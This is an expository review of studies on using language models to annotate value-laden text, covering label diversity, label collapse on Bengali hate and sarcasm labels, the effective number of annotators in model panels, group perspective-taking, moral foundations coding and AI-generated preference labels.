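Before the extra training, three of the four models had a typical R between 1.6 and 2.9, with the highest values on the international survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level. After about 3,000 training examples, every model's typical R was within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Smaller training sets could raise R. On one of the American surveys, Qwen3.5-2B's R rose to 2.22 before it came back down with more examples.

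Skobelev's team also had the models write computer programs and compared their variety with that of programs written by humans. The two Qwen models were too varied and the two Gemma models too uniform, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 matches human variety. Training on human programs moved all four models closer to 1. This is good evidence that tuned models do not always become too uniform, but it is weaker evidence for questions about values, because none of the four models was clearly too varied on the surveys.

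A ratio of 1 also doesn't show whether a model's labels are skewed. If people split 70 to 30 and a model splits 30 to 70, both have a collision probability C of 0.58, so R is exactly 1. The team proves that as a model's distribution approaches the human one, its collision probability must approach the human value, but the reverse does not hold. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which trained models on the survey answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries, reports a trade-off between matching cultures and keeping answers diverse. Its training set of only 280 respondents may have been too small to get past the early losses that Skobelev's team saw.

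Xiao and colleagues propose replacing preference tuning's penalty for leaving the starting model with a bonus for entropy, so that training maximizes expected reward plus entropy. At the optimum, the odds between two answers with rewards r_A and r_B are exp(r_A − r_B), which is 7/3 for a 70 to 30 preference, regardless of the starting model. In tests on two older models, a practical version of the method reduced the KL divergence between the model's answers and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 in one and from 1.16 to 0.68 in the other, a clear improvement but still far from a match. The method would also reproduce people's mistakes. If a tenth of annotators preferred a wrong answer to a factual question, a perfectly matched model would give that answer a tenth of the time, so developers would want to restrict the method to questions on which people legitimately differ.

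For annotation alone, a large model may not be necessary. Ni's team trained two small language models to predict the share of annotators who would choose each label. On the divided chatbot preferences, the better small model had an error of 0.094, about half that of the best large model (0.180). The small models also did best on most of the emotion labels. On divided hate speech, the best large model did better, with an error of 0.170 against 0.246 for the better small model. Training the small models required thousands of texts that several people had already labelled, with each person's answer kept.

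## Four models labelling Bengali posts

Since one model's labels vary too little, a project might use several companies' models as a panel, as it would use several people. *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) did this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 58,000 Bengali social media posts. Most of the labels were the ones the instructions prescribed for unclear cases, a result the team calls "instruction-induced label collapse".

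The models missed most of the hate that people found in the posts labelled by both. The evidence that the instructions caused this is much weaker, because the people had the same rule for unclear cases. Other studies suggest that a panel of models is equivalent to far fewer independent annotators than it has members, often only about two.

### The posts and the default rule

The posts come from Facebook, X, YouTube, TikTok, Likee and Instagram. Each one gets a topic (eight options), a sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), a yes-or-no label for hatefulness and another for sarcasm. Of these, hatefulness depends most clearly on the reader's moral views. Under the guidelines, criticizing an idea is not hateful, but attacking someone's identity or personhood is.

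If a post was highly ambiguous or lacked context, annotators had to give the default labels "Other", "Neutral", "No" and "No". Each model labelled a quarter of the posts, and all four labelled a shared fifth. People labelled 500 posts under the same guidelines.

The table shows how often each annotator gave the default label.

| Default label | Models, all posts | People, 500 posts | Claude, 500 | ChatGPT, 500 | Gemini, 500 | Grok, 500 |
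|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: Other | 51.8% | 58.2% | 33.8% | 85.4% | 78.0% | 88.2% |
| Sentiment: Neutral | 65.3% | 63.2% | 34.6% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Hateful: No | 95.4% | 90.8% | 94.8% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Sarcastic: No | 96.4% | 93.0% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 98.6% |

### Collapse or harmless posts

A file full of "No" labels may only mean that the collection contains little hate. Some of the posts are news headlines, such as one about growing crowds at Covid vaccination centres. People also gave the default labels most of the time, and they chose "Other" more often than the models did across the whole collection. The figures of 52% for "Other" and 65% for "Neutral" are therefore not evidence of collapse by themselves.

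The better evidence comes from the 500 posts, of which people labelled 46 hateful. ChatGPT labelled 9 hateful, Grok 10, Gemini 11 and Claude 26. Even if all 9 of ChatGPT's were among the 46, it missed the other 37. By the same calculation, the four models missed on average at least 70% of the hateful posts and at least 61% of the 35 sarcastic ones.

Pramanik and colleagues report higher miss rates, 79.9% for hate and 75% for sarcasm. The lower bounds are safer to use, because the higher rates appear to come from subtracting one total from another rather than from checking each post, and the totals don't match the counts the team publishes for each model.

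Claude clearly behaved differently from the other three models, although the paper also says that all four behaved alike. Claude used "Other" and "Neutral" much less than people did, and labelled 231 posts negative where people labelled 90. It labelled 33 posts sarcastic and people labelled 35, but these may not be the same posts.

The human labels are also a weak standard, because the paper doesn't report how many people labelled the 500 posts or how often they agreed. Even careful annotators can have very different thresholds, as Bazaid and Zubiaga's did for sexism, so an unusually strict or lenient annotator could change the size of the gap considerably.

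### What could have caused it

The team argues that because four models from different companies received the same instructions and gave similar labels, the instructions must be responsible. But Claude and the people also received those instructions. The models' prompt did contain one line that is not in the written guidelines, "Prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate", which may explain part of the gap between models and people.

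Every run included the default rule, so the study can't show what effect the rule had. To test this, the same models could label the same posts without the rule, and then again with the opposite rule, answering "Yes" when unsure. If the instructions caused the collapse, the share of "No" answers should fall sharply.

Models might ignore a default rule, since some ignore written definitions. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped the definitions in a codebook so that, for instance, the description of a march might appear under the label "rally". On American news reports about protests, a small Mistral model followed the new definitions 11% of the time and kept to the original labels 56% of the time. A default rule is easier to follow than a scrambled codebook, though, and ChatGPT or Gemini may follow instructions better than a small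 open model.

The models may also have missed hate because their Bengali is weak. To test this, bilingual people could translate the posts into English, explaining idioms where necessary, while the prompt stayed the same. If the models then found the hate they had missed, their Bengali was probably the problem.

Existing studies only suggest an answer. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bengali comments, half of them hateful. Many scored poorly (GPT-4o mini's F1 was only 0.42 on comments about politicians), and some models' scores changed a lot with the wording of the prompt. However, the models had to choose between five kinds of hateful content, including "offensive" and "harmful", so a model could recognize the hate and still pick the wrong kind. Scores rose with fewer labels.

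Some posts are hard to label even for a model trained specifically on Bengali. Bengali speakers often express contempt through exaggerated praise, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives the example "You're such a cave warrior". BanglaBERT, a Bengali classifier, gave it a hate score of only 0.21. Classifiers like BanglaBERT take no written instructions and have had no preference tuning, so models can miss such posts even when neither is involved.

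Pramanik's team offers a second explanation, that safety training makes models unwilling to label content hateful or sarcastic. Alipour's results on English posts suggest the opposite, since GPT-4o mini agreed most with the more easily offended annotators. Safety training is also unlikely to explain why ChatGPT found only two technology posts where people found 20, or three sports posts where people found 12. Preference tuning in general could still contribute, because reward-based training can turn a mild lean towards "No" into near certainty. Comparing the base and tuned versions of an open model on these posts would test that.

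The topic labels suggest a more mundane possibility, that the models searched for keywords instead of reading every post. The team gave each model a spreadsheet of posts and asked for a finished spreadsheet back. A chatbot handling thousands of rows may write a short program that searches for listed keywords and gives the default label to any post without one. The paper doesn't report whether this happened. Sending the posts one at a time would rule it out.

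### Agreement when almost every answer is "No"

All four models answered "No" to sarcasm on 96.1% of the shared posts. This is weak evidence that they agree about what counts as sarcasm, because two annotators who each say "Yes" to a random 1% of posts will agree 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01).

Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

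The table gives the average agreement between two models, worked out from the published figures.

| Label | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 98.1% | 98.1% | 0.00 |
| Hateful | 97.3% | 95.5% | 0.39 |

The models agreed slightly more often on sarcasm than on hate, but their agreement on sarcasm was no better than chance (a κ of zero). One model's "Yes" gave no indication of how the others would label the post. Among posts that at least one model called sarcastic, about 99% had only one such vote, so a majority vote would remove nearly all the sarcasm labels. The "No" labels may still be correct, since most of the posts probably weren't sarcastic.

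Accuracy is misleading for the same reason. An annotator that always answered "No" would match people on 90.8% of the hate labels but find no hate. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a test for whether a model can replace human annotators, describes a dataset where 89% of the majority scores are 5 out of 5. A model that always answered 5 would pass the test. To correct for this, the paper gives more weight to texts with rare labels.

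Classifiers trained on the models' labels showed the same problem. Pramanik and colleagues tested three of these classifiers on the human hate labels, and accuracy was around 0.9. Their average F1 over "Yes" and "No" was 0.48 or 0.49, compared with 0.48 for always answering "No".

### How many annotators a panel is worth

Several annotators are better than one because their errors partly cancel out, but errors that fall on the same posts don't cancel. Suppose each of n annotators has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two correlate at r. The variance of their average error is:

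σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent annotators it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent annotators:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Four models whose errors correlate at 0.8 are equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) = 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2, independent annotators. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise the number above 1/r, which is 1/0.8 = 1.25.

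Pramanik's team did not publish error correlations, but models that label most posts "No" by default can have highly correlated errors even when they share no understanding of the text. Suppose 70 of 1,000 posts are sarcastic, and each of four models labels a separate random 1% of posts "Yes". Their "Yes" labels are unrelated, so κ is zero. But each model misses about 69 of the 70 sarcastic posts, so nearly all their errors fall on the same posts. The errors correlate at 0.86, which makes the four models equivalent to 1.1 independent annotators.

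Three studies have measured effective numbers on other tasks. Kohli used nine models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared three recent commercial models with ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two prompts. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) included 1,000 English comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 people.

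| Study | Panel | Task | r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | 9 models | Which answer is better? | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges from small open models | Which answer is better? (safety data) | 0.27 | 3.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Which answer is better? (safety data) | 0.60 | 1.4 |
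| Li, Yu and Li | 32 models | Is the comment toxic? | 0.58 (implied) | 1.7 |

Labelling toxicity is the closest of these tasks to labelling hate. Li, Yu and Li also compared the share of models answering "toxic" on the same comments with the share of people who did. The 32 models together came about as close to the human split as 1.5 randomly chosen people would.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models on a general set of answer comparisons. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing,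 and more accurate models shared more of their errors. With a yes-or-no label, two models that are both wrong about a post always give the same answer, so the only question is whether they mislabel the same posts.

The cause of the shared errors is unclear. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a reinforcement learning method used for preference tuning, and the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. They used only about 200 pairs of answers, far too few to rule out preference tuning in general as a cause. Prompt wording seems to matter little. In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number at about 2.2, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9, but none of those prompts tested a default rule.

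People's errors correlate as well, partly because some texts are hard for everyone. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same sentence pairs would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. Kohli treats people as interchangeable, so the estimate would be too high for ten students from one university.

A unanimous panel of models is still more trustworthy than a divided one. Kohli's nine models were right on 91% of the sentence pairs when they all agreed and on 63% when they did not. But they were wrong on 9% of the unanimous cases, while independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on only about 0.02%. Disagreement is the more useful signal, since *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that 13 models split most on texts that also divide people.

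For value-laden text, the effective number can also make a panel look more representative than it is. All three studies count an answer as an error when it differs from a reference label, which for toxicity is the majority's. If four models always agree with the seven readers who find the comment about God's law offensive, they make no errors, but no model on the panel represents the view of the three religious conservatives.

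## When a model predicts a group's view better than one of its members

Asking one woman whether a comment is toxic tells researchers little about what share of women would call it toxic, because she can only answer yes or no. A model that estimates the share may come closer. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Fallback to Frontline* and found that one estimate from a large model was about as accurate as the averaged answers of three to five women.

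This is the best argument for using model annotators on value-laden text, and it is convincing for broad groups when a project can afford only a few people per text. It is much weaker when the project needs to know how one group's reading differs from another's. Amin's team did not test moral judgements, and warns against assuming that the result applies to them.

### Guessing the average

The task in this study is perspective-taking, which means predicting how a group would judge a text instead of giving one's own judgement. The target is the group's average judgement, which for a yes-or-no label is the share of members who would say yes. Both people and models can guess this share wrong, even when the person belongs to the group.

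The expected squared error of the averaged answers has three parts:

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Bias is how far the answers are from the target on average, V is the variance of a single answer, k is the number of answers averaged, and γ is the correlation between different annotators' errors. Collecting more answers shrinks only the last part.

Suppose members' own ratings of a comment vary around the group's average with a variance of 1. One member chosen at random then has an expected squared error of 1. A model that is always 0.5 too high has an error of 0.5² = 0.25, the same as the average of four members (1/4). Averaging more than four members reduces the error further, but repeating the model's label doesn't reduce its bias. The last column of the table adds people who guess the group's average, with an invented bias of 0.3, variance of 0.4 and error correlation of 0.25.

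| Answers averaged | Members' own ratings | One model, repeated | People guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Averaging members' answers matches the model's accuracy when the number of members equals the variance of their answers divided by the model's squared bias. If that variance is 1, matching a model that is off by 0.25 would take 16 members, and a single member would do better on average than a model that is off by more than 1.

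The column for members assumes that the project draws them at random from the group, which real projects rarely do. Hiring more annotators from the same university or website doesn't remove a bias they share.

### One estimate against several women

The main test used 120 online comments. For each comment, about 55 women and 54 men had said whether they personally found it toxic, and Amin's team recruited non-binary participants who added about 15 answers. Other people and the models then guessed what percentage of each group would call the comment toxic. The models ranged from those with 1 billion parameters to commercial models such as GPT-5.1.

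The three GPT models in the main comparison predicted the views of all three genders more accurately than a single person did, even when people guessed about their own gender. People usually guessed too low, and women were especially inaccurate about men. Accuracy varied greatly between models, though, and some did worse than people.

A model can be as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers and still misjudge the group's view by a wide margin. If 70% of women call a comment toxic, a single yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the average of three to five answers has a variance of 0.07 to 0.042. A model that always missed by the same amount would have the same squared error if it were off by 20 to 26 percentage points. On a comment that 98% of women call toxic, one woman's answer has a variance of only 0.02, and a model has to be within 14 points to match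 her. The model's advantage is therefore largest on comments that divide the group, where a few people's answers are least informative.

A study of social acceptability found an even larger advantage. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate it is to do things like laugh at a job interview or cry on a bus. Each of the 555 scenarios received about 40 ratings on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

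The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, who gave their own ratings while the models estimated the average. Someone who dislikes kissing at the movies but knows that most people tolerate it would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are already reporting a shared norm, which is plausible for belching in an elevator but less so for matters on which people hold strong convictions. GPT-4.5 also made some large errors, such as estimating 2.73 for reading in church when participants averaged 6.43, perhaps because participants pictured a prayer book. The models' errors were correlated, so averaging several models would not remove them.

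### Telling one group from another

A model can estimate several groups' averages well without capturing how the groups differ. If 70% of women and 64% of men call a comment toxic, a model that predicts 67% for both is off by only three points each time, but it misses the six-point difference needed to measure skew.

Amin's team tested for this by correlating the real difference between two groups on each comment with the estimated difference. For women and men, the correlation was 0.27 when people guessed about their own gender, 0.35 when they guessed about the other one, and 0.34 for the best model. None of these is high, and the differences between people and models were not significant. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 when people guessed about their own gender, but between 0.05 and 0.08 for DeepSeek-R1 32B and for reasoning versions of Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.1. The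 team concludes that people have a real advantage in this second comparison. The evidence is moderate because the team compared 19 models, and about one would fall significantly short by chance.

The models' errors were also larger for narrower groups. On DICES, the collection of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, all 16 models tested made larger errors for college-educated Black or Latino women than for college-educated people in general. Errors were also generally larger for Black raters than for White raters. Amin and colleagues attribute this to training text in which small groups rarely appear or are stereotyped.

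The small number of raters probably explains part of this. Each conversation has only about 11 raters for each combination of race and gender, and fewer of them have a degree. But that can't be the whole explanation, because several models did better on young men with little education than on young people in general.

Letting a model reason first often made its estimates worse. For a comment containing the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, but 89% did. The reasoning models tended to judge whether a comment met the definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would say it did, much as DeepSeek-R1 did with hate speech. This lowered their estimates, which improved accuracy for models that had been estimating too high and reduced it for the others.

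In Gemma 3 12B, post-training, which includes instruction and preference tuning, cut the variance from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the average bias from 0.009 to 0.098. The tuned model still gives the better single estimate, but averaging many samples from it barely improves that estimate, because hardly any of its error is random. The bias figures are averages over all 120 comments, in which overestimates cancel underestimates, so the base model may still make large errors on individual comments despite its average of 0.009.

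A group's average answer is also easier to predict than one person's, which may be why models can do well at this task even though sociodemographic prompting often fails.

### Texts that divide people and models alike

Another defence of model annotators is that people disagree about the same texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the three authors, all doctoral students, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and 13 models labelled the same texts with the same codebooks. The students then compared each model with one student at a time, separating texts on which the other two students agreed from texts on which they disagreed.

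In the seven studies where the students agreed with each other more reliably, the models matched the held-out student on about 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. The students conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or codebooks rather than from errors specific to models.

When two of three students disagree on a yes-or-no label, the third must side with one of them, so the held-out student is always in the majority on an ambiguous text. The 66% is therefore how often a model chose the majority label when the students split two to one. A label picked at random from the three students would match the majority 67% of the time, so the models behaved much like another student on these texts.

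It matters who the students were, however, because all three study at Harvard and a text counts as clear if they read it alike, even if a devout reader would disagree. Most of the 14 concepts were things like taxes, gun control and the enforcement of smoking bans, and only one was moral rhetoric.

Rewriting one vague codebook raised the students' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance, and brought several models to between 0.54 and 0.64. This suggests that ambiguity caused some of the earlier disagreement, but stricter instructions can also hide differences in values. The students also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the students less than most models did. A researcher who wants labels like a Harvard student's would probably do better with a model than a crowd worker. The crowd workers' disagreement may come partly from inattention and partly from interpretations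 that the students and models both lack.

### Do people miss moral content?

How well models appear to label moral foundations depends heavily on what counts as correct when annotators disagree. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 annotators on more than 100,000 English tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts. They used a Bayesian method rather than a majority vote. It estimates how often each annotator misses a foundation or wrongly sees one, then uses those rates to calculate the probability that the foundation is present.

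Suppose a tenth of comments express authority, and each annotator notices it half of the time and wrongly sees it in 5% of the other comments. If one of three annotators answers yes, the odds that the comment expresses authority are:

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.5 / 0.05) × (0.5 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.31

A majority vote would turn this 24% probability into 0%, and a rule that accepts any single "yes" would turn it into 100%.

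By this method, the models usually ranked in the top quarter of annotators. They missed 19.4% of the moral foundations on average, compared with 52.7% for people. But they more often labeled a foundation as present when it was absent, in 16.1% of cases compared with 10.1% for people.

In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), the same two researchers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same tweets and Reddit comments. They had counted a foundation as present if any annotator chose it. Under that rule, Claude Sonnet 4 missed authority in 57% of the Reddit comments where it was present, compared with 16.5% under the Bayesian method. Its false positive rate was similar under both (14% and 17%).

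One weakness of the Bayesian method is that Skorski and Landowska added each model as another annotator, so its labels helped determine which answers counted as correct. The news extracts have only about 1.3 human labels each, so the model supplied more than two fifths of their labels. The tweets and Reddit comments have between three and four human labels each, which makes those results more reliable. The method also assumes that every text has one true answer, so an annotator whose values consistently differ from the others' will look unreliable. This is a serious drawback for studying skew. The researchers acknowledge that their English, mostly Western data cannot show how models would perform elsewhere.

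As further evidence that people miss moral content, they report that an independent expert sided with the models on most of the disputed posts checked. One example is a Reddit comment urging someone to report a stolen cat to the police. No annotator had found any moral language in it, but Claude labelled it care, fairness and authority, with the explanation that the writer appeals to police authority. Care for the cat is a reasonable reading, but authority is doubtful because calling the police about a theft is ordinary practical advice.

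### An average from a divided group

An accurate average can hide how divided a group is, except when the label is yes-or-no, because the average then shows what share of the group answered yes. Amin's team reduced its toxicity scale to a yes-or-no label, and describes estimating averages as a first step towards estimating whole distributions.

Even a correct split doesn't show who disagrees, so you couldn't tell from it that the same three religious conservatives dissent on all 100 comments. Wang and Morgenstern (2024) raise a similar concern about demographic groups in *Large language models that replace human participants*. They compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic identities and found that models can make members of a group look more alike than they are.

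Amin and colleagues accept that the people affected need to take part in some high-stakes decisions, even if a model would estimate their views more accurately. If a platform is deciding which insults to remove, the people those insults target may reasonably want to be asked.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can match people's verdicts and still give different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* tested this with 500 short English scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. There were 100 scenarios on each of five topics: everyday morality, duties, justice, welfare and character. Each scenario was labelled by three people from a pool of only five, who share a broadly Central European background. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label 88% to 89% of the time.

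People and models also chose reasons from fixed lists. For everyday morality, they could pick any of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. For duties, they labelled an excuse as impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong, and could add principles from the same ten. For justice, they chose labels such as "deserved" or "partial" for the way someone was treated.

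In one scenario, someone refuses to pay at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the people and all the models reject the excuse, but two of the three people call it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model labels it morally wrong. The same pattern appeared across the scenarios about duties, where people most often answered "irrelevant" (38%) and the leading models most often answered "morally wrong" (57%).

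The table shows how much the reasons overlapped. For principles, the figure is the number that both annotators chose divided by the number that at least one chose. For the other two rows, it is the share of identical answers.

| Reasons | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday morality | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, duties | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
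| Status of an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Justice | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

People shared only slightly more reasons with each other than with models, which makes the paper's title seem stronger than its evidence. The models agree with each other more than people do, so they tend to differ from people in the same direction. They mention respect more often than people do and promise-keeping less often. But there were only five annotators, so one person's habit of ticking "irrelevant" could noticeably change the human figures. The stated reasons also don't prove how a model reached its verdict, according to the paper.

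A model's reasons for its labels still matter to someone who only wants the labels, because they affect how the model labels new texts. For example, someone might be unable to return a library book because a thief took their bag. The excuse is reasonable, but a model that reacts to any wrongdoing in the text might reject it.

### Authority in Portuguese

Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, looked for such shortcuts in moral foundations labels. The main subject was AMALIA, a model with 9 billion parameters that Portugal funded for European Portuguese. The texts were 748 comments from Trager's Reddit corpus, which other language models had rendered in Portuguese under human checks. AMALIA and two larger models labelled each comment for authority in two ways. They first answered yes or no after reading the whole codebook. Then they answered separate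 questions, and a fixed rule combined the answers:

(D and (A₁ or A₂)) or A₃ → authority

D means the comment refers to an authority or the social order. A₁ means it takes a stance on obedience or order, A₂ means it judges a power-holder's conduct or fitness for power, and A₃ means it takes a stance on hierarchy or tradition as values. Merely mentioning a president is not enough. The table gives F1 scores against the original labels.

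| Model and language of instructions | Whole codebook | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, Portuguese | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| AMALIA, English | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, English | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, English | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Pita concludes that AMALIA agrees with people almost as well as much larger models do, but that only about half of its performance can come from the theory's definition of authority. The first conclusion is too generous, because half of the comments count as authority and an annotator that always answered "yes" would score 0.67. AMALIA barely beats that score with Portuguese instructions and falls below it with English ones. The larger models don't score far above 0.67 either, partly because the human annotators had disagreed about most of the comments that count as authority.

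The drop to 0.36 does not prove that AMALIA uses shortcuts, because it may simply be bad at the separate questions. It answered yes to D for only 18% of the 448 comments that Pita kept for the final test. Better evidence comes from the 46 of those comments where AMALIA marked authority and no human annotator did. A panel of Claude Fable 5 readers attributed 36 of these errors to surface features, including 14 to general moral outrage and ten to the mere presence of an authority figure, as with the police and the stolen cat. The panel was one model with different prompts, and its first two readings agreed only 63% of the time.

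The test provides little evidence about Portuguese readers, because the labels come from Trager's American annotators. It did reveal that a quarter of the rows in the released corpus file are duplicates, which Trager's team confirmed. Removing them cut the positive labels for authority from 1,063 to 663. Other studies that used the file, possibly including Skorski and Landowska's, may have counted the same person's label twice.

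Shortcuts are most harmful when they affect some speakers more than others. Pita's earlier *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which four models applied 19 codes to 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the codes, the models' errors varied with the interviewee's characteristics. A classifier trained on human labels had this problem with only one code. If a model's ratings are 0.5 too high for refugees but correct for hosts, a researcher comparing the groups will report a difference that does not exist, whereas an error of 0.5 for everyone would cancel out.

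## Model labels in the datasets that shape AI values

When a developer uses one model's labels to train another, errors in those labels can affect how the second model answers everyone who uses it, whereas errors in labels that a researcher uses to describe a set of interviews stay in one study.

Three projects used models to label data in different ways. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a model choose the less harmful of two answers. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 score answers. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) created a dataset called ValuePrism by having GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties at stake in everyday situations.

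| | Constitutional AI | UltraFeedback | ValuePrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 42,496 prompts by crowdworkers and 140,335 by a model; models wrote the answers | 63,967 instructions from six public datasets; 17 models wrote 255,864 answers | 31,000 situations typed in by users of a public demo |
| Labeller | A language model, usually a base model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Labels | 182,831 choices between two answers | About a million scores from 1 to 5 | 218,000 values, rights and duties |
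| Human check | 18,409 comparisons of finished models | 400 pairs of answers, 100 of them from the dataset | A tenth of the dataset for quality, 683 items for agreement |
| Checkers | Crowdworkers hired through Surge AI | Three undergraduate and graduate students | Three Mechanical Turk workers per item, then just over 600 people in the United States |

All three teams trained models that learned from these labels, but no team tested whether the models also learned any skew in the labels towards some groups' readings.

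### A principle, two answers and a probability

Bai's team at Anthropic wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without people labelling any answers as harmful. They first had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, then trained it on the rewrites. The trained model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate "feedback model" chose between them.

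The feedback model's prompt contained the conversation, the two answers and one of 16 principles, picked at random. Under one principle, the model had to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

Suppose a user asks for help with a post arguing that same-sex marriage breaks God's law. Answer A drafts the post, and answer B declines and explains that the post would demean gay people. If the feedback model gives B a probability of 80%, the training file records 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A. The team mixed these records with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then trained a reward model and the assistant as in ordinary RLHF. The three religious conservatives who did not find the comment about God's law offensive might think that a wise and friendly person would draft the post, but the feedback model labels the answers without consulting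 them.

The 0.8 is the model's confidence in B, not a label distribution showing the share of people who would choose B. Bai and colleagues found these probabilities reasonably well calibrated on a set of test comparisons for which they had chosen the right answers themselves. Training on the probabilities worked much better than training on all-or-nothing labels.

When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The team limited them to between 40% and 60% because the assistant otherwise learned to give more extreme answers. Probabilities of 99% and 62% were therefore both recorded as 60%. This helped training, but it removed most of the information the labels might have held about how contested a choice was.

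Crowdworkers judged the assistants trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human harmlessness labels. But the comparison was not entirely fair to the human labels, because the team had told these crowdworkers to prefer an answer that engaged with the request over an equally harmless evasive one, and had collected the older human labels without that instruction. Bai and colleagues think those labels probably rewarded evasiveness. Part of AI feedback's advantage may therefore come from better instructions, which human labellers could also have followed.

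### A million scores from GPT-4

Cui's team built UltraFeedback because open-source developers had little preference data. Four models from a pool of 17 answered each instruction. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, rating each one for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason.

None of these is a moral label like "offensive" or "loyalty", and the team deliberately added no safety-oriented conversations. But helpfulness can depend on values. If a user asks whether to leave his job in Shenzhen to look after his father, readers with different ideas of filial duty will disagree about which answer is helpful.

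Three students compared 400 pairs of answers to check GPT-4's judgement. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with one another about 56% of the time, where random answers would give 33%. GPT-4 matched the students' majority in 68.6% of cases, while each student matched a majority made up of the other two students and GPT-4 in 60% to 63% of cases. Cui and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reflects collective human preferences better than the individual students do, but these figures measure agreement with different majorities.

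The tests of the finished model are more informative. The average win rate of a 13-billion-parameter chat model against older OpenAI models rose from 52.9% to 69.7% after reinforcement learning on GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons. The team then collected judgements from the students and from Claude 3 Sonnet on 266 of them. The table gives the trained model's win rate according to each judge.

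| Test set | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Students' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 95.1% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 73.5% | 46.3% |
| Average | 67.3% | 76.1% | 64.3% |

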